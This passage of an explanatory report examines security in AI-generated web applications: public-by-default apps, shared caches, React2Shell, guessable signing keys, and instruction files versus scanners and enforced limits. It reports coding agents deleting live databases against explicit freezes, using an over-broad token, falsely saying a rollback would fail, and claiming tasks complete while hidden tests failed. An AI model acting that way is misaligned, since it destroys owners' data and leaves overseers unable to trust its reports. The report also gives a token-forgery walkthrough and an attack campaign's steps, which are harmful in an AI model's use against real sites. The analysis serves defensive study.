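Whether the choice was hidden in those 90 runs depends on where the agent acknowledged the problem. If it warned the manager in words the manager understood, the manager would knowingly take a risk by publishing the site. If it left a comment in the code, a later reviewer could at least find it. But if the acknowledgement appeared only in the record of the agent's work, which few customers read, the manager would know no more than if the agent had missed the problem. Deng and colleagues don't break down the 90 runs this way. They also looked for acknowledgements only in runs that went wrong, so the 20.7% doesn't measure how often an agent that sees a risk fixes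 it.

### Applications that anyone can open

The choice to make an application public or private can also be hidden. The platform keeps this setting outside the application's code, and the owner sees the same pages either way.

In May 2026, the Israeli security company RedAccess reported on applications built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), its researchers said that some of these tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026), which describes a WIRED investigation, explains that the applications were easy to find because they are hosted on the platforms' own web addresses by default. RedAccess searched Google and Bing for those addresses.

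The reports differ on how many items exposed sensitive data. Axios wrote that about 5,000 of 380,000 public items contained sensitive corporate data. WIRED reported more than 5,000 applications with essentially no security, close to 2,000 of which seemed to expose private data. *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (The Hacker News, 2026), a later breakdown, suggests that WIRED's lower figure is correct. RedAccess found 380,000 public items. Roughly 5,000 of them looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those contained sensitive data.

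One hospital's application held summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, complaints, and staff schedules. Axios opened several other applications itself, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. WIRED couldn't be certain the data it saw was real, and Base44's owner, Wix, pointed out that anyone can fill an application with fake records.

The platforms said their customers had chosen to make the applications public. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that "Public apps being accessible on the internet is expected behavior" and that users can change the setting with a single click. Wix described disabling its access controls as a deliberate action.

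But if an application starts out public, its owner doesn't have to click anything to expose it. The platforms' settings differ, so Wix could be right about Base44 and RedAccess right about another tool. The owners' reactions are better evidence of what they intended. RedAccess contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen applications, who confirmed that data had been exposed. It also showed WIRED messages from Base44 users who thanked it for the warning and then secured their applications or took them offline. People who had knowingly accepted the risk would have had little reason to do that. A few dozen replies can't show what thousands of other owners knew, though, and owners who wanted a public site would have had less reason to reply.

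KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes a second survey, which the Hamburg security company Crissy Field conducted with the newspaper Handelsblatt. Handelsblatt reported the findings on November 3. Crissy Field found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to a visitor who hadn't logged in.

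That is normal for a shop or a blog, so Crissy Field also checked what the records contained. In 7,403 of the 24,664 cases (30%), they included email addresses. The researchers then used the key that each site gives its visitors to make further, read-only requests. They found more than 200,000 chat messages from one forum and over 1,000 records with passport numbers elsewhere.

Crissy Field says that the 30% isn't a confirmed leak rate, because some of the addresses were public contact details or test data, and that the archive doesn't represent all Lovable applications. The 30% therefore doesn't show an increase from the 10.3% that Palmer found in Lovable's showcase in 2025, using a different sample and test. Crissy Field and RedAccess both sell security services, so they benefit from alarming totals, but the examples that journalists checked don't depend on those totals.

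Lovable called the problem industry-wide and still holds users responsible for security. It scans each application for missing access rules when the user publishes it, but a more thorough scan runs only if the user starts it. Users who don't know about the second scan get only the weaker one.

A November report by the security company Claroc had similar findings about applications built with the chatbot Grok, according to *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026). Many of the applications were harmless, but one contained an intensive care patient's clinical briefing.

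### When defaults could make things worse

Better defaults could make an application look so complete that people stop checking it. The following example uses invented numbers to show how that could cancel out the defaults' benefit.

Suppose an application involves many choices that affect security. Without defaults, 20% of them are unsafe. The code looks rough, so somebody reviews it carefully and catches half of the unsafe choices, which leaves 10% of all the choices unsafe.

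Only 5% of the choices that defaults cover are unsafe, but the rate for the other choices is still 20%. With the defaults, the application looks finished, and the reviewer catches only a tenth of the unsafe choices.

| | Unsafe before review | Share that review catches | Unsafe after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defaults | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Defaults, covered choices | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Defaults, uncovered choices | 20% | 10% | 18% |

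The result depends on how many choices the defaults cover. If *c* is the covered share, the unsafe share after review is

4.5*c* + 18(1 − *c*) = 18 − 13.5*c* percent.

The share of choices that end up unsafe is below 10% only when *c*, the share the defaults cover, is greater than 8/13.5, or about 59%. If the defaults cover 40% of the choices, 12.6% end up unsafe, which is worse than having no defaults. If they cover 80%, 7.2% do.

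The break-even point depends heavily on how much review declines. If the reviewer still catches 30% of the unsafe choices, the defaults need to cover only about 38%. If review doesn't decline at all, any coverage helps.

The calculation also counts every unsafe choice as equally harmful, which probably overstates the benefit of the defaults. They can't cover some choices, such as who may read patient records. Suppose an unsafe choice of that kind does ten times as much harm as one a default could cover. With the other numbers unchanged, the defaults would have to cover about 94% of the choices to reduce the total harm. A framework could therefore settle most of an application's routine decisions and still leave the clinic worse off if people stopped checking the rest.

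### Whether people really check less

Nobody appears to have tested whether people review generated code less carefully when it looks finished, so no experiment supports the fall from 50% to 10%. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research, mentions the nearest evidence, a finding that developers who used AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about its security. Misplaced confidence could well lead to less checking, but the finding is about using an assistant, not about how complete the code looked.

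The pace of development also suggests that people don't read much of the code. In Deng and colleagues' collection, the median project had 8,254 lines and took a little over eight days from first commit to last, so reviewing all of it would have required reading roughly a thousand lines a day. They infer that careful review before publication was unlikely. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that a polished appearance led people to review the code less.

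A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle this. Researchers would give programmers the same appointments controller, which lacks an ownership check. Half would get it with tidy pages, passing tests and a confident summary from the agent, and the other half with plain pages and a few unfinished features. If fewer people in the first group found the missing check, the worry would be justified.

The opposite might also happen. A reviewer who knows that Rails escapes text and rejects unlisted form fields doesn't have to check every page for those problems, and can check who may open which record instead. If the reviewer then caught 70% of the unsafe choices that the defaults don't cover, up from 50%, only 6% of all choices not covered by the defaults would remain unsafe. The reviewer would need to know what the defaults leave out.

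A simple reply to the whole argument is that many of these users would never have reviewed anything. RedAccess's chief executive, Dor Zvi, whose mother builds applications with Lovable, told Axios, "I don't think she will think about role-based access". Joel Margolis, a security researcher quoted by PPC Land, gave the example of a marketing employee with no security background who wants a website, and said the tools "do what you ask them to do".

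People like these catch no unsafe choices in review, with or without defaults. In the invented example, they would have 20% unsafe choices without defaults and 20 − 15*c* percent with them, so even defaults that covered only 30% of the choices would reduce the figure to 15.5%. There is no break-even point, because these people had no effective review to lose. The reply seems right about the clinic's manager, who couldn't have judged the controller however rough it looked. It is less convincing for a software team that used to read its code and has stopped.

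It also assumes the manager would have published the site anyway. If the agent had produced something that looked half-built, the manager might have hired a programmer or kept the paper diary. KIberblick warns companies about internal tools and prototypes that people later began using with real data. Defaults that make a prototype look ready could put more patients' records at risk even if they reduce unsafe choices in each application.

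## Deployment defaults and failures shared by many applications

Once patients rely on the clinic's site, its safety also depends on how the program runs. Defaults often determine how many copies of the program the server starts, which database the agent can reach and whether anyone can undo a deletion. The manager can't see any of this by clicking through the pages.

### A cache that is right for one process

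Suppose the appointments page has become slow and the manager asks the agent to add caching, which means keeping a copy of an answer so that the program doesn't have to work it out again. As Amplifying found, newer models often write their own cache. The clinic's might look like this:

```ruby
class AppointmentCache
  LISTS = {}

  def self.for(day)
    LISTS[day] ||= Appointment.where(starts_at: day.all_day).to_a
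  end

  def self.clear(day)
    LISTS.delete(day)
  end
end
```

The program fetches Tuesday's appointments from the database once and keeps the list in its own memory. When someone books or cancels a Tuesday appointment, the controller calls `clear`, and the next visitor gets a fresh list. This works as long as the server runs a single process (one running copy of the program).

A few months later the site is busier, and the manager moves to a hosting plan that runs two processes. Each process has its own memory and therefore its own copy of `LISTS`. The host may send a request to either process.

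| Time | What happens | Process | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A receptionist opens Tuesday's list | A | Shows Ms Ito at 10:00, correctly |
| 9:01 | A doctor opens the same list | B | Shows Ms Ito at 10:00, correctly |
| 9:02 | Ms Ito cancels | B | B updates the database and clears its own copy |
| 9:03 | The receptionist reloads the list | A | Still shows Ms Ito at 10:00 |
| 9:04 | The receptionist reloads it again | B | Shows 10:00 as free |

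If *n* processes each hold a copy, one change leaves *n* − 1 copies out of date. A reload that reaches a random process then shows the old list with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, or half the time with two processes and three quarters with four. Process A keeps returning the old list until somebody changes another Tuesday appointment through it or the server restarts.

Nothing raises an error. The database is correct, and tests that run in one process pass. The receptionist may well blame the browser. The problem gets worse if the booking page uses the cached list to find free times, because it can then offer a slot another patient has just taken.

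In an example that Amplifying published, Fable 5 stated the assumption. It wrote that its cache was "the right fit for a single-process deployment" and that the owner could switch to Redis, a separate program that can hold data for several processes, once the application ran in more than one. Cached copies also expired after 30 seconds by default, which would limit how long the clinic saw an old list. But whoever changes the hosting plan has little reason to read the cache's code or an old chat.

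Given the same request, Sonnet 4.5 chose Redis but planned to have the program fall back to memory if Redis wasn't available. This fallback keeps a site running when Redis crashes. But if somebody forgets to give the live server the address of Redis, each process could start using its own memory without anyone noticing, and the clinic would get stale lists even though the code appears to prevent them.

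A default shared cache would prevent this. New Rails 8 applications keep cached data in a database table that every process can read, so an agent that uses Rails' own cache in production doesn't have to know how many processes are running. An agent that writes its own cache could make the program block a second process from starting as long as the cache is kept in memory. The manager would then get an error on the day of the upgrade, when the cause would be easy to find.

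The same assumption can weaken a security measure. If the clinic's login page counts failed attempts in memory and allows five a minute, running the application as two processes allows an attacker up to ten.

### Access to live data

An agent that can reach the live database can do serious damage with one command. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters.

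Lemkin hadn't realised that the preview and the live application used the same database. A command therefore destroyed real records, when it would have destroyed only test data if the preview had used a separate database.

Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and wrote that this should never be possible. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups.

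The Stack called the affair a storm in a "vibe-coded teacup" and criticised Lemkin for believing the agent about the rollback. A backup did exist and worked, but many customers of a platform for non-programmers would have had only the agent to ask.

Separate databases for development and live use, with the agent confined to development, would have prevented the loss. Masad's team started rolling out this separation within days, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the first version as a beta. Replit now documents the separation as the rule for every application. The agent can edit the development database but can only read a copy of the live one. When the owner publishes, Replit flags changes to the database's structure that could remove data and asks for approval before applying the changes to the live database.

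The new default still leaves some decisions to an owner who may not understand them. If the agent renames the column `reason` to `visit_reason`, the owner has to confirm during publishing that this is a rename, or Replit drops the column's data. Publishing also copies row-level security policies but not triggers or grants. A trigger that logs every change to a prescription would work in the preview but be missing from the live site, even though the pages would look the same.

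The separation covers only databases that Replit manages. Replit warns in its documentation that an application may instead use an outside database, such as one at Supabase, through a connection stored in its secrets. An agent with access to that connection might still be able to delete live records. Copying an application on Replit's older system also bypassed the separation, because the copy kept the original's database address and both used the same data. Replit shut down the remaining shared databases in June 2026.

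### A token with too much access

In April 2026 another company, the car rental software maker PocketOS, lost its live database even though it had a separate test environment. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credentials problem during a routine task in the test environment. The agent tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's host, but that volume held the live database. PocketOS had instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked.

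Separate environments didn't help because the agent had found a token, a key for sending commands to Railway, on the user's machine. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* says PocketOS's founder had created the token only to manage web domains. But it worked for everything in the account. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, acknowledges that narrower tokens existed but that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed.

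A second default made the deletion final. Railway kept a volume's data for 48 hours when somebody deleted it in the dashboard, but deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the same command through the API. Railway had built the API for deployment scripts, which repeat steps an engineer has already chosen. Supabase's dashboard and SQL differed in a similar way.

Accounts of the backups differ. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports Crane's account, that the backups were stored on the deleted volume and were lost with it. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Railway recovered the data, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

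Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that volumes deleted through its API would also be kept for 48 hours. That default would have made the PocketOS deletion reversible, though the service would presumably still have stopped until somebody noticed. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion.

Neither default would stop an agent with the live database's password from deleting every row, because deleting rows leaves the volume in place. To recover the data, the clinic would need a backup that none of the agent's credentials can delete.

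### A flaw in the starter application

Each database loss affected one company, because each agent ran one bad command. A flaw in a framework's default can expose every application built on that framework at the same time.

Next.js is built on React, a JavaScript library for web pages. Newer versions let a browser call a function on the server. The browser packs the function's inputs into a request, and React unpacks them on the server. On November 29, 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported that an attacker without an account could craft a request that made the server run the attacker's code during unpacking. React (2025) published a fix on December 3 and gave the flaw the maximum severity score, 10. The flaw became known as React2Shell.

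The React team warned that an application without such functions could still be vulnerable if it supported React Server Components, the wider feature that includes them. Story and Markbåge (2025), in *Security Advisory*, list the affected Next.js applications as those that used the App Router, the framework's newer system for organising pages, on any unpatched release of version 15 or 16. Applications still on a stable release of version 14 were not affected.

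Datadog Security Labs confirmed that a new, blank application from `create-next-app`, the Next.js counterpart of `rails new`, was easy to exploit. If the clinic's agent had started from that template, an attacker could have taken over the server before the agent wrote any pages. Even a perfect access policy in the application wouldn't have helped, because an attacker who can run code on the server can use the application's database password.

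Attackers began exploiting the React2Shell defect within hours of its announcement, according to CyberScoop's *Attacks pinned to critical React2Shell defect surge, surpass 50 confirmed victims*. The following week, scans by the Shadowserver Foundation found vulnerable code at more than 644,000 domains, and a Wiz researcher estimated that half of the exposed systems were still unpatched.

The repair also reached many applications at once. Story and Markbåge's advisory included a single command, `npx fix-react2shell-next`, that checks a project's version and updates it. According to Vercel's *Summary of CVE-2025-55182*, the company, which develops Next.js and hosts applications, added firewall rules that applied to every project it hosted without the owners doing anything. Vercel still warned owners to upgrade because the firewall couldn't stop every attack.

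Vercel then refused to deploy vulnerable versions. Vercel's *New deployments of vulnerable Next.js applications are now blocked by default* explains that an owner can override the block with a setting called `DANGEROUSLY_DEPLOY_VULNERABLE_CVE_2025_66478`, which makes the exception very explicit. But the block applies only to new deployments, so it doesn't protect a site that its owner has already published and no longer maintains.

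### The same flaw a year later

In November 2026, attackers were still using React2Shell. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* describes an automated campaign that stole more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims. CloudSEK sells security services, but its researchers worked from the attacker's own files, including a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data. Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, reports more than 400 victim organisations, so many of the 19,000 victims may be individuals or separate servers of the same organisation.

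IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) summarises how it works:

1. Every three minutes, the attacker's software checks public logs of new website certificates, which browsers need for a secure connection.
2. It tests whether each new address runs Next.js.
3. It sends a single request that exploits the flaw.
4. If that succeeds, it copies passwords and keys from the server's settings and files, and connects to the victim's databases.

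A new site can be in the queue within minutes of getting its certificate. By then fixed versions had been available for almost a year, so a new site would be vulnerable only if it used an old version. An agent could install one, since Willison complains that Claude Code writes outdated version numbers. None of the reports says how many of the victims' applications were built by agents.

How far a flaw spreads depends on whether the faulty part is on by default. The Hacker News' *Next.js Patches Critical AVIF and Windows Flaws Enabling Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) covers two more critical flaws from August 2026. They affected only applications that ran on Windows or had optimisation turned on for AVIF, an image format, so neither would have affected a typical new application on a Linux server. React2Shell, by contrast, affected applications that didn't use server functions. If React had kept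 the unpacking code off until a programmer wrote a server function, those applications would have been safe, though everyone else would have had one more setting to manage.

### The same key in unrelated applications

Applications can safely share working code, but they should never share a secret key. A patient's login token may contain an account and a role, and the server signs it with a secret key. Anyone who learns the key can forge a token for any account. Rails uses the same method to generate keys for all new applications, but each one gets its own long random key and won't start in production without one.

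A language model that writes a key as text tends to produce a likely string, which makes the key easy to guess. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) reports on 20,656 applications that its researcher generated by asking a range of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for production-ready code. The string `supersecretkey` appeared in 1,182 of them, or 5.7%. Each model tended to repeat different keys. GPT-5's most common key was `supersecretjwt`, where JWT is a standard format for login tokens.

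The researcher used it to break into a restaurant's ordering system that GPT-5 had written:

1. Log in as an ordinary customer and copy the token, which anyone can read without the key.
2. Change the role in it from `customer` to `admin`.
3. Sign the new token with `supersecretjwt`.
4. Put it in the browser's storage in place of the old one and open the administrator's pages.

The application checked for the administrator role before changing an order and used safe database queries, but one guessable string made the access policy useless. Across the whole collection, Invicti found fewer classic flaws, such as SQL injection, than it had expected.

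The share of live sites that somebody could enter this way could be lower or higher than 5.7%. It could be lower because Invicti's researcher sent prompts straight to the models, so no agent had the chance to run a command that generates a random key. Nobody deployed the applications either, and an owner might have replaced the key before doing so. The share could be higher because the 5.7% counts only one of the repeated strings. Invicti has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells a scanner that now checks for these strings, but it has published the applications' code, so other researchers can repeat the count.

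The clinic's own setting could look like either of these lines:

```ruby
KEY = ENV["LOGIN_KEY"] || "supersecretkey"   # runs with a key anyone can guess
KEY = ENV.fetch("LOGIN_KEY")                 # stops if nobody has set a key
```

If the manager forgets to set the key, the application still runs with the first line but stops with the second. The second line is the safe default, but an agent trying to get a demo running has a reason to write the first.

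Repeated keys also suggest that separately written applications can all fail together. If a few models write most of them, thousands of applications can have the same flaw without sharing a component. Then there is no maintainer to publish a fix and no version number to identify the affected sites.

### Shared failure against shared repair

A flaw in a shared component lets attackers target every project that uses it, but the maintainers can fix it once for everyone. If the flaw is in a library for login tokens, a program can find every project that lists the vulnerable version. In Ong and Vikati's study, Codex wrote its own token code instead of using a library. That search would miss such code, so somebody would have to find and read each replacement separately.

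A rough calculation shows when a shared component is safer than hand-written replacements. Let *r* be the chance that attackers learn of a serious flaw in the shared component in a given year, and *u* the share of applications still unpatched when the attackers reach them. Attackers then break into an expected share *ru* of the applications. For hand-written replacements, let *q* be the share with a serious flaw and *f* the share of those flaws that attackers find and use in a year. The expected share is then *qf*, so the shared component is safer when *ru* is less than *qf*.

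With invented values of 10% for *r*, 30% for *q* and 10% for *f*, the results are:

| Applications still unpatched when attackers arrive | Break-ins, shared component | Break-ins, hand-written code |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 30% | 3% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% | 3% |

The shared component is therefore safer if fixes reach more than 70% of applications in time, but patching at the pace of React2Shell's first week would not reach that share.

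The hand-written column assumes that attackers don't bother with small, unusual sites. If automated tools let them find and use 40% of the flaws, the figure would rise from 3% to 12%, and the shared component would be safer even if nobody patched it. Deng and colleagues' audits suggest that agents can already find many such flaws when they have the source code. Attackers usually don't have it, so 40% may be too high for now, but obscurity will probably protect these sites less over time.

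These are averages, and the two kinds of failure differ in timing. The 5% in the table's last row means that in one year out of ten, attackers break into half of all applications within days of each other. The timing may not matter to one clinic, but it would matter to a health service that depends on thousands of clinics, because they would all need the same few specialists at once.

How quickly a fix spreads depends mainly on who can apply it. A host can act for every customer, as Vercel did with its firewall and Supabase did when it scheduled stricter grants for all projects. Owners who must upgrade their own sites first have to know what software they run. Kelly Shortridge of the cloud company Fastly told CyberScoop that some companies were surprised to find they were vulnerable to React2Shell. The clinic's manager, who asked for a booking site, may never have heard of Next.js and so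 may not realize that a headline about it applies to the clinic.

For an owner like that, a shared component is better than hand-written code if the host or an agent keeps it up to date, and possibly worse if nobody does. The manager would be just as ignorant with hand-written code, but attackers wouldn't have a ready-made exploit for it. Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* mentions a partial solution, an agent that can prepare the upgrade for a vulnerable project, though somebody still has to accept the change.

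Application owners can have very little time to patch a shared vulnerability. Story and Markbåge advised anyone whose application was online and unpatched at 1 p.m. Pacific time on December 4, the day after the announcement, to replace its secret keys, starting with the most critical. An attacker could already have copied them by then, and a copied key keeps working after the upgrade. Each owner had to replace their own keys, even though the React developers could fix the library for everyone.

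## Instructions, automatic checks and enforced limits

Vercel's firewall protected customers who had never heard of React2Shell. No company can supply the clinic's access policy that way, so somebody has to get it across to the agent. The manager could write "patients may open only their own appointments" in a file that the agent reads. A programmer could set up a scanner that looks for missing ownership checks, or make the database return nothing until somebody writes a policy. The choice matters most when the agent leaves out the check anyway:

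| Safe default | Clinic example | If the agent ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A sentence in a project file | The page works, and any patient can open any appointment |
| Automatic check | A scanner that reads each change | The page works, and a warning appears if the scanner recognises the problem |
| Enforced limit | A database that requires a policy | The page shows no appointments until somebody writes one |

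### How an instruction reaches the model

Many coding agents look in the project for a file of standing instructions. AGENTS.md is an open format for these files, and its website suggests including security considerations. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic, the agent reads this file when a session starts and passes it to the model as a user message after the system prompt. The clinic's rule therefore reaches the model as text in the prompt, much like the manager's request. Anthropic calls such files "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that if two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

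A rule may also never reach the model. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or private CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or above it. A programmer who creates a CLAUDE.local.md to note a personal preference therefore stops Claude Code from reading the shared AGENTS.md, including the rule about appointments, on that computer.

Agent skills are longer sets of instructions for particular kinds of task. According to Anthropic, the agent first loads only each skill's name and description, and reads the rest if the model judges the skill relevant. A security skill can hold much more detail than a one-page file, but a model that treats the prescriptions page as an ordinary feature may never read the skill's full instructions.

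Rails has had an AGENTS.md since April 2026, but its 197 lines are for people changing Rails itself. Ruby AI News (2026) reports that the developer Abdelkader Boudih objected that one line would do, because models' training already covers Rails conventions. That may be true of the conventions, but no model's training covers the clinic's access policy.

People don't often use instruction files for security. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) found that security guidance made up about 4.4% of the instructions in the Cursor editor files it examined.

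### One paragraph, 400 applications

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested what a written security instruction does. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 web applications twice from the same descriptions, once with and once without a paragraph of security requirements at the end of the prompt, such as hashing passwords, setting security headers and making sure that users act only on their own resources. Andročec then ran the same scanners on all 400 applications.

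| Average per application | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner findings, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Scanner findings, Codex | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| Packages the application installs directly, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Packages the application installs directly, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

A drop of about a third is a good result for one paragraph. But most of it came from problems like missing headers and cookie settings, and nobody confirmed that the findings were exploitable. The scans also didn't include logging in as one user and requesting another's record, so the experiment can't show whether the agents obeyed the sentence the clinic needs most, the one about users' own resources.

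Serious warnings about the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but serious warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344. The number of warnings per package didn't rise, so the increase came from the agents installing more packages. Some of those packages were unnecessary. Andročec compared 38 pairs of applications whose descriptions didn't mention users. Of the applications generated with the security paragraph, 36 declared a login or session package, compared with 17 of those generated without it. The agents apparently treated "secure session cookies" as a feature to build.

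The number of serious warnings varied greatly with the choice of package. Among the JavaScript applications built with the paragraph, 67 used at least one of three packages whose installation tools had known flaws, and averaged about five serious warnings each. Another 12 used only equivalent packages without those tools and had no serious warnings. Andročec suggests naming the packages in the prompt, though the 12 applications weren't a random sample.

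### Where instructions help less

Security instructions helped less in other experiments. In *Broken by Default* (2026), which used older models, a security prompt lowered the average rate of vulnerable code only from 64.8% to 60.8%. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 on feature requests for large existing projects. Telling the agent which kind of weakness to avoid raised the share of solutions that were both correct and secure from 11.8% to 15.1%.

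Andročec's explanation is that an instruction works best when the agent starts from nothing and is still choosing its defaults. This would fit Sun and colleagues' finding that agents write much less secure code when similar code in the project is insecure, but the comparison is loose because the studies used different models and tests. If the explanation holds, the manager should write the rule about appointments before the project has any controllers.

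Instructions can also do harm. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents small web projects with and without a 278-word file of rules. One rule told them to add idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request so that a double click doesn't charge a customer twice. Another told them to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for the keys. Three agents left the keys out. Codex added them, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests had passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

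Dhuri couldn't show that the file improved security, because even without it the agents wrote none of the bugs the study checked for. Dhuri also tested a gate that blocked forbidden requests to a test service. Agents rarely attempted such requests, with or without the file, and the gate stopped the few they made while it was in place.

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested the reverse case, with files that steered agents towards insecure code. The effect was small and varied between agents and models. On one task, DeepSeek's output described the file as an adversarial instruction to be disregarded, but the code it produced was insecure, although it had produced secure code without the file. With one attempt per task, this could be chance, but it's a reason not to rely on an agent's report that it followed or ignored a rule.

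*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites a finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that instruction files raised the cost of running the model by over 20% without significantly improving how often agents completed their tasks. That finding is about instructions in general, and a clinic might be willing to pay 20% more for a rule that keeps its records private, if the rule worked.

### What a scanner recognises

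Since version 7.2, released in August 2024, Rails has included the security scanner Brakeman in new applications, along with a settings file that runs it on GitHub for each proposed change. Brakeman reads the code without running it and looks for known patterns. Brakeman's *Warning Types* lists SQL injection, cross-site scripting and mass assignment, among others. Each warning has a high, medium or weak confidence rating.

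The list includes the clinic's problem. Brakeman's *Unscoped Find* check warns against looking up a user's record directly and recommends searching only the logged-in user's records. But Brakeman (2014) introduced this check as optional, and optional checks don't run by default because they may raise many false alarms or slow the scan. The command `brakeman --optional-checks` lists the optional checks in the installed version.

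Turning the check on might not help the clinic. In Code Climate's copy of the check's source code, it examines only models that must belong to another model. The clinic's scaffold stored the patient's name as plain text, so `Appointment` doesn't belong to another model and, going by that code, the check would skip it. The scanner would give no warning about the least protected version of the application, and would start to warn only after somebody had linked appointments to patients.

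The scanner could then give unnecessary warnings. If each doctor belongs to a branch of the clinic, the public page that uses `Doctor.find(params[:id])` matches the same pattern. So does code that fetches an appointment and checks the user on the next line. Semgrep, another scanner, has a similar rule, which warns that the lookup may be dangerous if the model is sensitive, but the clinic has to decide whether it is.

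A policy that exists but is wrong is harder still:

```ruby
@appointment = Appointment.find(params[:id])                      # no policy
@appointment = current_user.branch.appointments.find(params[:id]) # wrong policy
@appointment = current_user.appointments.find(params[:id])        # right for patients
```

The second line starts from the logged-in user, as Brakeman recommends, so it doesn't match the pattern. But it lets every patient open the appointments of everyone else at the same branch. The same line might be correct for a receptionist.

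The scanners of app-building platforms have had the same problem. According to Palmer, Lovable's first scanner tested whether a database table had a policy, but not whether the policy kept anyone out. A platform could do better by creating two test patients in each application and having one request the other's records. This test would catch the second line above if somebody had told the platform that patients shouldn't share appointments, which it would need to know because users of other applications, such as forums, normally can read each other's records.

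A clean report can also mean that the scanner analyzes little of the code. In Andročec's experiment, tools that read source code and package lists reported about seven findings per application for JavaScript and Python but only 0.6 for PHP. Tools that tested the running applications found nearly the same number in all three languages. The PHP applications probably weren't safer, since one of the PHP tools produced just four findings across 60 applications and no tool checked their packages. By contrast, all 31 places that Dhuri's checkers flagged in the agents' code were false alarms.

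### Making the unsafe version fail

Enforced limits could replace some written rules. Claude Code, for example, has permission settings that block an action even if the model attempts it. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) searched 481 public CLAUDE.md files for rules that such settings could replace. A setting can block the exact command in "Do not run rails credentials", but the built-in controls can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because they can't check a commit for secrets. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules Yan found had an equivalent control, depending on how strict the matching was. Someone writing the file can't tell from it which rules a setting could enforce.

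Claude Code's settings can't enforce most rules, including the clinic's rule about appointments. They control which commands the agent runs and which files it touches, not which records the finished application shows to a patient. The programming language, the framework or the database has to enforce that limit.

Google has done this in its own code. Christoph Kern and colleagues there call the approach safe coding, and for database queries it works roughly like this:

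1. The database library refuses ordinary text as a query. It accepts only values of a special type, which could be called `TrustedSql`.
2. A programmer can normally make such a value only from text written in the source code.
3. Anything that a visitor typed goes in separately, so the database never treats it as part of the command.
4. If a programmer joins the two, the result has the wrong type and the program doesn't compile.
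5. Rare exceptions go through a function with a conspicuous name, and security engineers review its use.

In a simplified form, with the clinic's query:

```
query("SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE doctor = ?", doctor)           // compiles
query("SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE doctor = '" + doctor + "'")    // doesn't
```

The same approach applies to HTML, with a type that only escaping functions and trusted templates can produce. Rails marks trusted strings in a similar way, but any programmer or agent can call `html_safe` without approval.

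Wang, Bangert and Kern (2021), in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, reported that cross-site scripting flaws became less common in Google's code during a two-year rollout of these rules for code that runs in the browser. Google's published figures are clearer for memory errors, the kind of flaw in Sun and colleagues' C projects. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after its developers began writing new code in languages that prevent them. These are before-and-after comparisons, and a share can also fall because other flaws become more common, but a drop as large as Android's is hard to explain without the change of language.

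The approach should suit coding agents well because a compile error goes straight back into the prompt, and the agent can't finish a working application without dealing with it. Jha and colleagues found that most defences proposed for vibe coding rely on the model's judgement instead.

### A login without an access policy

Rails 8, released in November 2024, can generate a complete login system:

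```
bin/rails generate authentication
```

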